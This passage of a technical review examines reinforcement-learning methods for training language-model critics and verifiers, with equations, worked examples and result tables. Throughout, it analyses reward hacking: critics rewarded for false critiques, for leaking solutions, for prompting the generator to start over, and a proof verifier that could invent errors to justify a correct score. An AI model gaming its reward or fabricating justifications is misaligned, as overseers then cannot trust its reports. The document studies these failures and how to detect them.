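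The team therefore switched to GRPO, with eight critiques of the same program in each group and one revision for each critique. Rewarding improvement over the first attempt, as Yao and colleagues did, would make no difference here, because the first attempt's score is the same throughout the group and cancels out when the average is subtracted. That score does matter when a group contains different first answers, so *ReCrit* (2026), which trains the reviser rather than the critic, gives separate scores for correcting a wrong answer and for keeping a right one.

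GRPO doesn't remove the noise, and on hard problems many groups give the critic no training signal. If each revision has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail in about two-thirds of groups (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because training then concentrates on problems where the critique can make a difference. They trained on 18,820 problems, with four initial programs for each.

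### A two-state model of repeated revision

To show what a critic needs to do well, Xie and colleagues treat each answer as being in one of two states, correct or wrong. Let *k* be the probability that a correct answer stays correct after a round of critique and revision, and *f* the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. If a share *a*ₜ of answers is correct after round *t*, then

$$a_{t+1}=k\,a_t+f\,(1-a_t),\qquad a_\infty=\frac{f}{f+(1-k)}$$

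The second expression is the level that accuracy approaches after many rounds, when the generator corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. The paper considers a strong critic and a weak one, both starting with 10% of answers correct.

| Critic | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: keeps 90% of correct answers, fixes 30% of wrong ones | 10% | 36% | 52% | 61% | 75% |
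| Weak: keeps 70%, fixes 15% | 10% | 21% | 26% | 29% | 33% |

For the strong critic, the first round gives 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.36. These figures follow from the chain alone and describe the latest answer in each round. The paper's simulation adds an imperfect classifier to select the best answer from all attempts, so its success rates differ.

Long-run accuracy depends only on the ratio of the repair rate to the breakage rate. Halving the strong critic's breakage rate from 10% to 5% or doubling its repair rate to 60% would raise long-run accuracy from 75% to about 86%. A critic can also make a good generator worse. With the weak critic, a generator that starts with 50% correct falls to 42.5% after one round and keeps falling towards 33%.

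### What CTRL achieved with its own generator

After reinforcement learning, one round of critique and revision with CTRL's critic raised accuracy on CodeContests from 7.88% to 11.76%. The untrained critic reached the same accuracy when it could see the test results, which CTRL's critic could not. The same generator reached 10.67% with critiques from GPT-4o, a stronger model without this training. Further rounds raised CTRL's accuracy to 14.18%, 15.15% and, after the fifth, 16.24%, even though it had trained only on single rounds.

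Nearly two-thirds of the CTRL critic's improvement over the supervised critic came from revisions breaking fewer correct programs. With the supervised critic, 3.03% of all programs went from correct to wrong, compared with 0.85% with the CTRL critic. Few programs were correct to begin with, so these figures amount to about 38% and 11% of the correct programs. The share of all programs that went from wrong to correct rose less, from 3.52% to 4.73%.

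The F1 score of the critic's verdicts rose only from 68.55 to 69.10. Reinforcement learning thus made the critic's advice much safer to follow but did not make the critic much better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

In the two-state model, CTRL keeps about 89% of correct programs, which is similar to the strong critic, but it fixes only about 5% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would reach 17.8% after three rounds and 22.0% after five, but the measured values are 15.15% and 16.24%. In the model, all wrong programs are equally easy to fix, whereas in practice the first rounds probably fix the easy ones and leave the hard ones.

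On easier problems, more of the generator's first solutions are already correct, leaving fewer to fix and more that a revision could break. The generator solved 77.83% of the basic programming tasks in MBPP+ without critiques. Five rounds of critique lowered this to 76.03% with the untrained critic and 74.60% with GPT-4o, but raised it to 78.68% with CTRL. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, one round raised accuracy from 30.54% to 33.21% with CTRL and to 32.14% with the untrained critic.

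The LiveCodeBench programs also became slower. Of the revisions made after CTRL's critiques, 16.61% exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.54% of first attempts and 8.93% of revisions made after GPT-4o's critiques. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because CTRL leads to more comprehensive programs. There is another possible cause in one of CTRL's published critiques. The task is to count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counts each kind separately and adds the results, so it counts substrings that meet both conditions twice. For the string "01" and *k* = 1, it returns 6, although the string has only three substrings.

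The critique correctly says that the program mishandles this overlap. But it also falsely claims that the program looks only at unbroken sequences of the same digit and fails to consider every part of the string. It then recommends replacing the fast method with nested loops that check every part. A generator that follows this advice will write a program that is correct but slow on long strings. If the program finishes in time, the critic earns the full reward despite its false claim.

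### Averaging over several revisions

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, reduced the noise by having the generator write eight revisions for every critique. If a critique gives the generator a 30% chance of success, the standard deviation of its score falls from 0.46 with one revision to 0.16 with eight. Their critics review solutions to mathematics problems, and the reward has two parts:

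$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{verdict correct}] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer wrong and rejected}]\;\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}R(y_j)$$

The symbol **1**[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and *R* is 1 if a revision reaches the known correct result. A critic can earn the second part of the reward only by rejecting a wrong answer, so it cannot gain by criticising a correct answer that the generator then reaches again.

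Tang and colleagues included the second part because more accurate verdicts had barely improved the revisions. Supervised training of a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B had raised its verdict accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition problems, from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the generator's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. They found that the critiques often located an error without saying how to fix it, or merely restated the problem.

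With eight critiques per answer and eight revisions per critique, each answer can require 64 revisions. To save computation, the team trained the critic for 600 steps on verdicts alone (λ = 0), then for 300 steps with both parts of the reward (λ = 1). The generator's accuracy on AIME25 rose from 14.4% without a critic to 21.2% with the fully trained one. Most of this gain was possible without rewarding revisions. The first 600 steps brought accuracy to 18.5%, and another 300 steps on verdicts alone would have brought it to 19.6%. The revision reward therefore added 1.6 points on AIME25, and 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other problem sets.

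This comparison is unusually clear evidence for the revision reward because both critics started from the same point and trained for the same number of steps. The effect is small, though, and Tang and colleagues made the comparison with only one model. With a stronger reasoning model, adding the revision reward raised accuracy on AIME25 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered it on the other two sets.

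### False critiques and lucky revisions

A revision can pass although the critique was wrong, simply because the generator does better on its second attempt.

GRPO can heavily reward a false critique when the revised program passes by luck. Suppose all eight critiques of a program are false, and a revised program has a 10% chance of passing whatever the critique says. At least one of the eight revisions passes in 57% of groups. If exactly one does, its critique receives an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Over many groups this mostly evens out, because no kind of false critique leads to a lucky pass more often than another. But critiques that reliably make the generator start again are a lasting problem. When a program is hopeless, a fresh attempt may be more likely to pass than a repair, so the critic can earn rewards by asking for a fresh attempt, whatever it says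 about the old program.

CTRL may have learned to do this to some extent. On CodeContests, the average similarity between original and revised programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.313 with CTRL and 0.482 with the untrained critic. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CTRL recommends major restructuring when needed. But the figures would look the same if the generator were often ignoring the details of the critique and starting over. An extra attempt alone can't explain CTRL's advantage over the untrained critic, because both critics give the generator one. But the advantage could still come from CTRL's critiques causing more thorough rewriting, regardless of their details.

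Giving the generator a fixed instruction to start again would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this control. Akyürek and colleagues tested a control of this kind with the message "Improve the answer." It did almost as well as their critic on the sorting task. A related control is to use the critic's computation for more attempts by the generator. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, this worked about as well as critiques.

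Researchers can also keep the form of a critique and remove its content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) reports preregistered placebo tests of this kind on small code models that tried to repair their own programs. In one comparison, the placebo finished ahead of the real feedback, 12 to 10. The numbers are too small to show that the placebo is better, and these models were not critics trained on revision success. But when a placebo does as well as the real feedback, the improvement is not evidence that the content was useful.

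### Critics that hand over the solution

If a critic can solve the problem itself, the easiest way to get a good revision may be to tell the generator the solution. In mathematics, a single number can be enough. Xie and colleagues therefore forbid direct solutions in their prompt, and Tang and colleagues' prompt includes the instruction "Do not expose any answer!" Tang and colleagues also filtered their supervised examples to remove critiques that might leak solutions. But neither reward penalises leaking, so reinforcement learning can favour critiques that leak the solution despite the instruction.

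The line between advice and a solution is also hard to draw. One of CTRL's published critiques concerns numbers arranged in a circle, with a record of which neighbours are equal. It suggests a suitable data structure, explains how to process each equal and unequal pair, and describes the final check for contradictions. It contains no code, but a competent programmer could write the program from it without looking at the original.

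The output of Tang and colleagues' Qwen-based critic grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during reinforcement learning. They interpret this as more detailed criticism, but a critic that writes this much may also be solving the problem itself and steering the generator towards its solution. Either could explain a higher success rate.

Leakage doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working program. But a critic that succeeds by solving the problem will help little with problems it cannot solve, which are the ones where people most need a check on the generator.

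If a critic is rewarded only for its effect on the generator, training could move its language away from ordinary usage, and the generator might respond to text that means nothing to people. Akyürek and colleagues warned of this problem, called semantic drift, but found little sign of it in their samples. They suspected that this was because GPT-3 responds best to natural language.

### True critiques that the generator cannot use

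The reward can also be too low, because a true critique earns nothing if the generator doesn't know how to make the repair.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested how much revisions in writing tasks depend on the critic and how much on the generator. They first kept the generator fixed and replaced smaller critics with larger ones. A model judge rated the larger critics' critiques as better, but on average the revisions improved little more than before. They then kept the critiques fixed and used a larger generator, which followed the critiques more closely and produced considerably larger improvements. A reward based on the revision therefore measures how well a critique suits a particular generator. Training on it can teach the critic to leave out a serious problem that this generator can't fix and mention a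 smaller one that it can.

*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, and treats feedback that brings no visible improvement as neutral. This avoids explicitly penalizing criticism that is true but unusable. But the critic is trained with GRPO, so if another critique of the same answer led to an improvement, the neutral one's reward is below average and that critique still becomes less likely.

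### Tasks without a test

Essays and research reports have no unit tests, so a person or a model has to judge whether a revision is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses preferences between revised answers to train critics on five tasks. Nobody has to rate the critique itself, but the reward still depends on the judge's preferences. It also gives a critique credit for improvements the critique did not cause.

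Kim and colleagues try to credit critiques for better revisions more carefully. They give a language model judge the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether the aspect in question improved, and whether everything stayed true to the instruction. Its overall score, from 1 to 10, is the reward. In principle, an irrelevant critique should now score low even if the revision happens to be better. A critic with 8 billion parameters trained this way led to better results than critics rewarded only for the quality of the revision or only for the quality of the critique.

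They also trained the generator on its own successful revisions, alternating this with further training of the critic so that the critic could adapt to the generator's new abilities. The generator's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.33 to 76.72. But here both the reward and the benchmark scores come from judges' opinions. If the judge cannot tell whether a complaint is justified, a critic can again be rewarded for sounding convincing. Checking revisions with a program was meant to prevent this.

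*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains its critic on what actually happens after an agent acts, rather than rewarding it for successful revisions. The critic learns to predict, in words, what will follow an action, and bases its critique on several such predictions. The agent revises its action after reading the critique, then trains to choose the revised action directly. This works for agents because their actions have observable consequences, but a finished essay has no comparable consequences for a critic to predict.

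## Rewarding a correct verdict, alone and with revision success

A critic can get a reward for a successful revision without being able to tell whether the first answer was right. CTRL's critic, for example, made revisions much safer, but reinforcement learning barely improved its verdicts. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found the same weakness in mathematics and argue that it also limits how well revisions work. If the critic accepts a wrong answer, its critique gives the generator nothing to correct, and if it rejects a correct one, the generator may spoil it. *Critique-RL* therefore rewards the verdict directly.

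### Three revision rewards and their side effects

Xi and colleagues first tested rewards based only on the generator's answers, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They built both the generator and the critic from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. After training the generator to follow critiques faithfully, they froze it. They first trained the critic to imitate critiques from another version of the same model, filtered by whether the revision was correct, and then trained it with each of three rewards. The rewards differ in how they score the four possible transitions from first answer to revision.

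| First answer → revision | "Revision correct" reward | "Improvement" reward | "Correction" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct → correct | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Resulting critic | over-cautious | over-cautious | over-eager |

With the first two rewards, revisions spoiled fewer correct answers, but the critic hardly got better at helping the generator fix wrong ones. It mostly encouraged the generator to leave its answers unchanged. With the correction reward, the generator fixed more wrong answers but kept spoiling correct ones. None of the three rewards improved the verdicts overall. Each made the critic better at judging either correct or wrong answers, and worse at judging the other kind.

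A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a critic can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, so it can only approve everything or reject everything. The generator's first answers are correct 66% of the time, about the 3B model's rate on GSM8K. If the critic rejects everything, the generator fixes 30% of the wrong answers and makes 20% of the correct ones wrong. Under the revision-correct reward, approving everything earns 0.66 on average and rejecting everything earns 0.63, so the critic learns to approve. Under the correction reward, approving earns 0.13 and rejecting earns 0.21, so it learns to reject.

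### Why two of the rewards train the same critic

The improvement reward looks stricter than the revision-correct reward, because it subtracts a point when a correct answer becomes wrong. A short derivation, which is not in the paper, shows why the two nevertheless produce similar critics. Let *x* be the question, *y* the first answer, *c* the critique and *y*′ the revision, and let *R* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The improvement reward is *R*(*y*′) − *R*(*y*), and its expected policy gradient is

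$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(y')-R(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)\big]-R(y)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

The generator wrote *y* before the critic wrote anything, so *R*(*y*) does not depend on the critique and can stand outside the expectation. The expectation next to it is zero, because the probabilities of all possible critiques always add up to one:

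$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)\big]=\sum_c\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

This leaves exactly the gradient of the revision-correct reward. The two rewards therefore give the critic the same update on average, though the noise in the updates can differ. With GRPO, the noise is also the same, because the subtracted term cancels within each group.

The table shows this too. Under both rewards, keeping a correct first answer earns one point more than spoiling it, and repairing a wrong one earns one point more than leaving it. Under the correction reward, however, keeping a correct answer earns only 0.2 more than spoiling it, so a repair counts five times as much as keeping a correct answer.

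### Training the verdict first

Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic judges each step of a solution and then the final answer. It gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The generator doesn't need to write a revision, so this stage avoids the noise that revisions add. A KL penalty keeps the critic close to the imitation-trained model it started from.

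In the second stage, the reward is

$$r=R(y')+0.2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{verdict correct}]$$

and the KL penalty now pulls the critic towards the model from the first stage, so that it doesn't lose what it has learned about verdicts. A critique with a correct verdict and a successful revision earns 1.2. A successful revision after a wrong verdict still earns 1, and a correct verdict with a failed revision earns 0.2. The verdict therefore matters most when the revisions all succeed or all fail. In such a group, a reward for revisions alone would teach the critic nothing, but the verdict reward can still separate the critiques.

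The paper gives conflicting values for the weight, 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix. A weight of 0.9 would make a correct verdict worth almost as much as a correct revision. The appendix has results only for values from 0.88 to 0.92, so it doesn't show whether the choice between 0.2 and 0.9 matters.

Tang and colleagues used the same order in RefCritic, but because they had found that more accurate verdicts barely improved revisions. Xi and colleagues had instead found that rewarding revisions barely improved verdicts. Both results suggest that a critic mostly learns the skill it is rewarded for.

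### What Critique-RL gained

Xi and colleagues trained critics on three sets of mathematics problems and tested them on held-out problems from each. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions. STaR, a rival method, repeatedly trains the critic to imitate its own critiques that led to correct revisions. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and critic.

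| Critic | MATH: accuracy after revision | MATH: correct verdicts | GSM8K: accuracy after revision | GSM8K: correct verdicts | AQuA: accuracy after revision | AQuA: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | – | 75.66% | – | 63.39% | – |
| STaR | 54.06% | 69.71% | 80.52% | 81.03% | 57.87% | 72.18% |
| CTRL | 53.86% | 71.42% | 81.35% | 83.44% | 64.96% | 71.66% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 85.20% | 87.72% | 90.43% | 65.75% | 78.09% |

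The paper's headline gain of 9.02 points is the average improvement over having no critic. Xi and colleagues also applied CTRL's method to these problems, and it improved accuracy by 5.1 points on average, so Critique-RL's lead over it is 3.9 points. Most of that lead comes from GSM8K and MATH. AQuA's test set has only 254 questions, so the 0.79-point lead there amounts to two questions.

The improvement in verdicts is larger and more consistent, and it is clearest when the generator is strong. Xi and colleagues paired their 7B critics with a reasoning model that already solved 84.6% of MATH-500, a subset of MATH, so a critic that approved every answer would have been right 84.6% of the time. CTRL's critic gave correct verdicts 84.8% of the time, and Critique-RL's critic 93.0%. The answers improved much less, with accuracy rising to 85.8% with CTRL and 86.6% with Critique-RL. A critic that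 recognises a strong model's mistakes may still be unable to correct them.

A single model trained to correct its own answers can also get most of this improvement. One such method, SCoRe, reached 56.52% on MATH with the same base model, less than two points below Critique-RL. But its verdicts were correct only 72.51% of the time, so a separate critic has a clearer advantage for someone who wants to know which answers to trust. A separate critic can also work with other generators without being retrained.

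To find out which parts of the method matter, Xi and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, using the 3B model.

| Version of Critique-RL | MATH: accuracy after revision | MATH: correct verdicts | AQuA: accuracy after revision | AQuA: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Without the first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Without the second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
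| Second stage without the verdict reward and KL penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Second stage with the improvement reward | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Second stage with the correction reward | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

Rewarding the verdict seems to matter more than doing so in a separate first stage. A critic trained on both rewards from the start gives correct verdicts on MATH 79.7% of the time, compared with 69.3% for CTRL. Adding the separate stage raises verdict accuracy by another three points and accuracy after revision by one point.

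Accurate verdicts aren't enough to produce better revisions. On MATH, the critic trained only on verdicts gave far more accurate verdicts than CTRL's, but the revisions based on its critiques were slightly less accurate (45.9% against 46.1%). In one published example, the critic correctly rejects an answer after the first stage of training but gives poor advice, and the revision is still wrong. After the second stage, the critic gives useful advice on the same answer and the generator corrects it.

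Replacing the revision-correct reward with the improvement reward lowered accuracy slightly, a difference of seven questions on AQuA. The difference is more likely to be chance, because the two rewards have the same expected gradient. Xi and colleagues instead suggest that the revision-correct reward does better because it matches what the test measures.

The verdict reward may also improve the critic's feedback. Xi and colleagues ran a test in which an outside checker supplied the correct verdict, so the critic only had to give useful feedback. All the methods did better with this help, and Critique-RL still did best.

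The method also extends to summaries of news articles, which can't simply be marked correct or wrong. A reward model scores each summary, the critic writes its own score from 1 to 10, and the verdict reward grows as the two scores get closer. The critic's average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98, and the revised summaries received somewhat higher scores from the reward model. In this version, a verdict counts as correct if it agrees with the reward model, so the critic also learns any biases the reward model has.

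### Separate rewards for repairing and preserving answers

The problems with the over-cautious and over-eager critics suggest that the value of each transition should be set deliberately. *ReCrit* does this for the model that receives the criticism. The model answers a science question, reads a short comment and answers again. The comments come from templates that challenge the answer, request a check or express approval. They contain no information about the question, so the model has to decide for itself whether to change its answer. This training is also relevant to critics, because a false critique does less damage if the generator can resist it.

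The model earns 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a correct one. It loses 1 for abandoning a correct answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. Keeping a correct answer is worth 1.6 points more than abandoning it, and correcting a wrong one is worth 1.1 points more than leaving it wrong. This avoids the imbalance in Xi and colleagues' correction reward that made their critic over-eager.

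Across three sets of questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with 9 billion. The best rival method brought the smaller model to 41.71%. In tests on the larger model, second answers were only 0.17 points more accurate than first answers when the reward depended on the final answer alone, compared with 4.21 points when it depended on the transition.

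Part of the final improvement comes from an additional model, which reads the candidate answers after the exchange, reasons briefly and chooses one. Without it, the larger model reached 53.00% accuracy. Training raised the share of all answers that the larger model corrected from 2.78% to 8.11% and lowered the share it spoiled from 2.68% to 1.68%, as intended. The additional model raised accuracy to 55.59%, but it also raised the share of spoiled answers to 4.58%, which is higher than before training.

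*ReCrit* attributes the reward's success partly to its wider spread within each group of attempts, but a wider spread isn't always useful. Suppose four attempts at a question all end correctly, two because the model corrected a wrong answer and two because it kept a correct one. A reward for the final answer would cause no update. Transition rewards of 1 for each correction and 0.6 for each kept answer give advantages of +1 and −1, so the update discourages the two responses that kept a correct answer. The drop in spoiled answers suggests this did little harm overall.

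The size of the small penalty for staying wrong also matters. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of corrected answers from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, the model corrected fewer answers and made more correct answers wrong, apparently because it had learned to change its answers too readily.

### A score and a reward for visible improvement

*ProCrit* combines a verdict reward with a revision reward for a critic that helps detect sarcasm in posts with images. The critic writes feedback and gives the draft analysis a score of 0, 1 or 2. Its reward for the score is the score minus 1 if the draft's label is correct, and 1 minus the score if the label is wrong. The critic earns another point if the revision corrects a wrong label, loses a point if it makes a correct label wrong, and gets no revision reward otherwise. It also earns a small reward for following the output format.

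The paper says the score reward is meant to improve calibration, so that the score reflects how good the draft is, but the formula doesn't encourage this. If the critic believes the label is "correct" with probability *p*, a score of *s* earns (2*p* − 1)(*s* − 1) on average. The best score is 2 when *p* is above one half and 0 when it is below, even if the critic is only 51% sure. Training therefore pushes the critic to use the score as a plain verdict. A penalty that grows with the square of the error would instead favor intermediate scores when the critic is unsure.

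The revision reward is less novel than it looks. Sarcasm detection has only two labels, so changing an answer's label either corrects it or makes it wrong. The reward is therefore the same as the improvement reward in Xi and colleagues' comparison, and within a GRPO group it trains the critic exactly as rewarding a correct revision would.

On a standard test set, the F1 score for detecting sarcasm was 81.1 without revision and 75.9 when the model revised its draft without feedback. It was 81.5 with feedback from a critic trained only by imitation and 83.1 with feedback from the fully trained critic. On an older version of the test set, the scores were 78.4, 77.1, 79.4 and 80.7, in the same order. Reinforcement learning thus accounts for most of the critic's improvement over no revision on the first set and just over half on the second.

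It's harder to say which reward produced the benefit. Removing the score reward lowered the results to 82.2 and 79.6, and removing the revision reward lowered them to 82.6 and 79.4. But removing the reward for correct formatting lowered them by a similar amount, to 82.4 and 80.1. Differences of this size may be partly chance.

The critic also helped find more sarcastic posts but led to more false alarms in some data. On Reddit posts, which were not in the training data, recall rose from 91.4% to 93.7% but precision fell from 79.2% to 75.7%, so the F1 score dropped from 84.8 to 83.7.

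When there are only two labels, a correct verdict reveals the answer, because a generator told that its label is wrong can switch to the other one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the critic's explanations were any good. In mathematics, by contrast, the generator still has to find the correct result after a rejection.

### Critiques as a step towards a score

Many models that write critiques are meant to produce a score for training another model. A conventional reward model reads an answer and outputs a number directly. A generative reward model first writes an assessment of one answer or two, and then gives a score or names the better one. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists several generative reward models, including Auto-J, which can score one answer or compare two, and DeepSeek-GRM, which also writes the principles behind its scores.

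Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) describe an early version, called CLoud, in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. They argue that a conventional reward model must do all its reasoning in a single pass, and that writing a critique lets it do more. CLoud keeps the part of a language model that produces text and adds a reward head, which turns the question, answer and critique into a number.

A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote example critiques of pairs of answers and also chose the better answer in each pair. CLoud first learned to imitate these critiques. Ankner and colleagues then replaced the examples with CLoud's own critiques and trained the complete model to minimise

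$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y^+,c^+)-s(x,y^-,c^-)\big)\;-\;\lambda\big[\log p(c^+\mid x,y^+)+\log p(c^-\mid x,y^-)\big]$$

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the other one, *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ are CLoud's critiques of them, and *s* is the score. σ converts the difference in scores into a probability that *y*⁺ is better. The first term rewards scores that rank the answers correctly, and the second, with weight λ, keeps the model able to write critiques.

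On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preference, CLoud chose the better answer more often than a conventional reward model, by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 with 70 billion. CLoud was also somewhat better at choosing the best of 16 answers, which raised the chosen answers' win rate against another model's answers by 1.84 and 0.89 points respectively. Training the reward head on CLoud's own critiques was essential. When it was trained on the larger model's critiques instead, these win rates fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, probably because the critiques it was given in use then differed from those in its training.

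These results show that critiques help a model score answers, but nothing in CLoud's training rewards a critique for being true. The first term can teach the model to draw better conclusions from its critiques, but doesn't favour the more accurate of two possible critiques. The second term only makes the model repeat critiques it has already written, including the bad ones. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, 2025) addresses part of this problem with Critic-RM, which filters the model's own critiques for quality before training on them. Critic-RM improved accuracy by 3.7% to 7.3% over both conventional reward models and prompted language models. Xie and colleagues still describe the critiques from both systems as mainly a by-product of scoring, with little advice that a generator could act on.

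### Correct verdicts for wrong reasons

Reinforcement learning on the verdict favours critiques that reach the correct verdict, but it rewards a false reason as much as a true one that leads to the same verdict. If a critic finds the real error in 60% of wrong answers and guesses on the rest, rejecting half of them for invented reasons, it rejects 80% of wrong answers. A quarter of those rewarded rejections cite an error that doesn't exist.

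A critic needs some ability to reach accurate verdicts on new answers, so its reasons are unlikely to be pure invention. But it may use that ability without showing it in the critique. In mathematics, it can solve the problem itself, compare results and then write a plausible explanation for rejecting the answer. Guessing also succeeds more often with verdicts than with revisions. A critic that picks the better of two answers at random is right half the time, whereas a generator rarely reaches the correct solution of a hard problem by chance.

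The revision reward partly checks the critic's reasons, because false advice should lead to fewer correct revisions. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o use reference solutions to assess 600 critiques that had helped the generator correct a wrong answer. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of them as high quality and judged that 96.2% gave the correct verdict. In the rest, about one in 26, the generator corrected its answer despite a wrong verdict. These results are encouraging, but they cover only successful critiques, so they don't show how often the critic's reasons are right in general.

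*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) starts with a reward for a correct verdict and treats the reward's failure to account for the critique's reasoning as noise. To reduce this noise, the paper has the generator write several revisions for each critique, uses them to estimate the critique's quality, and adds that estimate to the verdict reward. On MATH-500, this made a 7B model better at solving problems and critiquing solutions, whether it trained only on critiques or on critiques and answers together. The estimate still depends on the generator, which can succeed after a bad critique or fail after a good one, so some researchers instead check the critique's claims directly.

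For generative reward models, the same concern has led to tests that assess the critique separately from the choice. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares several training methods on pairs of answers for which people had written feedback. GPT-5.5 turns the feedback on each pair into a checklist of three to seven points, then matches each claim in the model's critique to at most one point. If *M* is the total strength of the matches, *a* the number of claims and *h* the number of points on the checklist, the score is 2*M*/(*a* + *h*). A critique with five claims, three of which fully match points on a four-point checklist, scores 6/9, or 0.67. The score does not depend on whether the model chose the better answer. One weakness of the measure is that a true claim lowers the score as much as a false one if no person mentioned it in the feedback.

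### Bugs that a classifier missed

Conversely, a critique can name a real error that a model trained to give verdicts misses. For example, the largest discriminator in the CriticGPT work outputs only the probability that a program is free of inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues tried to make it as good as possible by adding a large amount of code from other sources to its training data and tuning the mixture, but CriticGPT's critics still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs on which it was most confidently wrong.

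The critics' success is surprising if a critique only explains a judgement the model has already made. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that discriminator training doesn't extract everything the model knows, and left further comparison to future work. One possible reason is that writing a critique makes the model go through the program piece by piece, whereas the discriminator must judge it all at once. Ankner and colleagues use the same idea to argue for CLoud.

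The comparison favours the critics in one respect. A critic makes several comments on each program and gets credit if any of them names the bug, and the 54% figure doesn't account for its false complaints. A discriminator could also catch every bug by flagging every program, but naming a particular hidden bug is much harder than flagging a program, so the critics can't have done this well by complaining indiscriminately. If developers used a classifier to decide which programs needed a critique, they would never see the critiques that caught these bugs.

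## Rewarding critiques whose individual claims hold up

A critic can make false claims and still earn a reward for its verdict or for the revision. The direct remedy is to split the critique into separate claims, have a second judge (usually another language model) check each one, and base the reward on the results of those checks.

The rule that turns these decisions into a reward matters as much as the checking. The critique of the "/safedir" program makes one important true claim (the path check is insecure), one trivial true claim (files open only for reading) and one false claim (the program specifies no mode). If the reward is the share of true claims, this critique scores 2/3, and the critic can raise the score by adding trivial true claims. If the reward only subtracts points for false claims, the critic's safest option is to make no claims at all.

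### How a proof verifier could earn its reward with invented errors

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model from November 2025 that writes and checks mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final number that a program could compare with a known result, and a correct number can follow from faulty reasoning. The team therefore trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list the errors in a proof and then score it. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

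To obtain training data, the team collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematicians scored a random sample of these proofs. The verifier then trained with GRPO on the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

Here *s* is the mathematicians' score, *s*′ is the verifier's score, and *R*_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the mathematicians scored 0 earns half the reward.

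The reward formula does not include the errors a verifier lists, so a verifier that recognises a bad proof can score it 0, invent a gap and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability. It affects only flawed proofs, because a verifier that correctly scores a proof 1 has no errors to report.

### Adding a second verifier

To close this gap, mathematicians rated each of the first verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier to predict these ratings, using the same kind of reward as for the first. They call its task meta-verification.

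The second verifier is instructed to check whether the proof contains the steps that the analysis attributes to it, whether each reported defect exists and is explained accurately, and whether the score fits the defects. It does not have to solve the problem or grade the proof. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported defects are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If none are wrong, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording or score contains a mistake.

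The team then trained the first verifier further, multiplying its old reward by this rating. The table shows the effect for a proof with one real but minor gap, which the mathematicians scored 0.5.

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Old reward | Second verifier's rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real gap and an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
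| Names only an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
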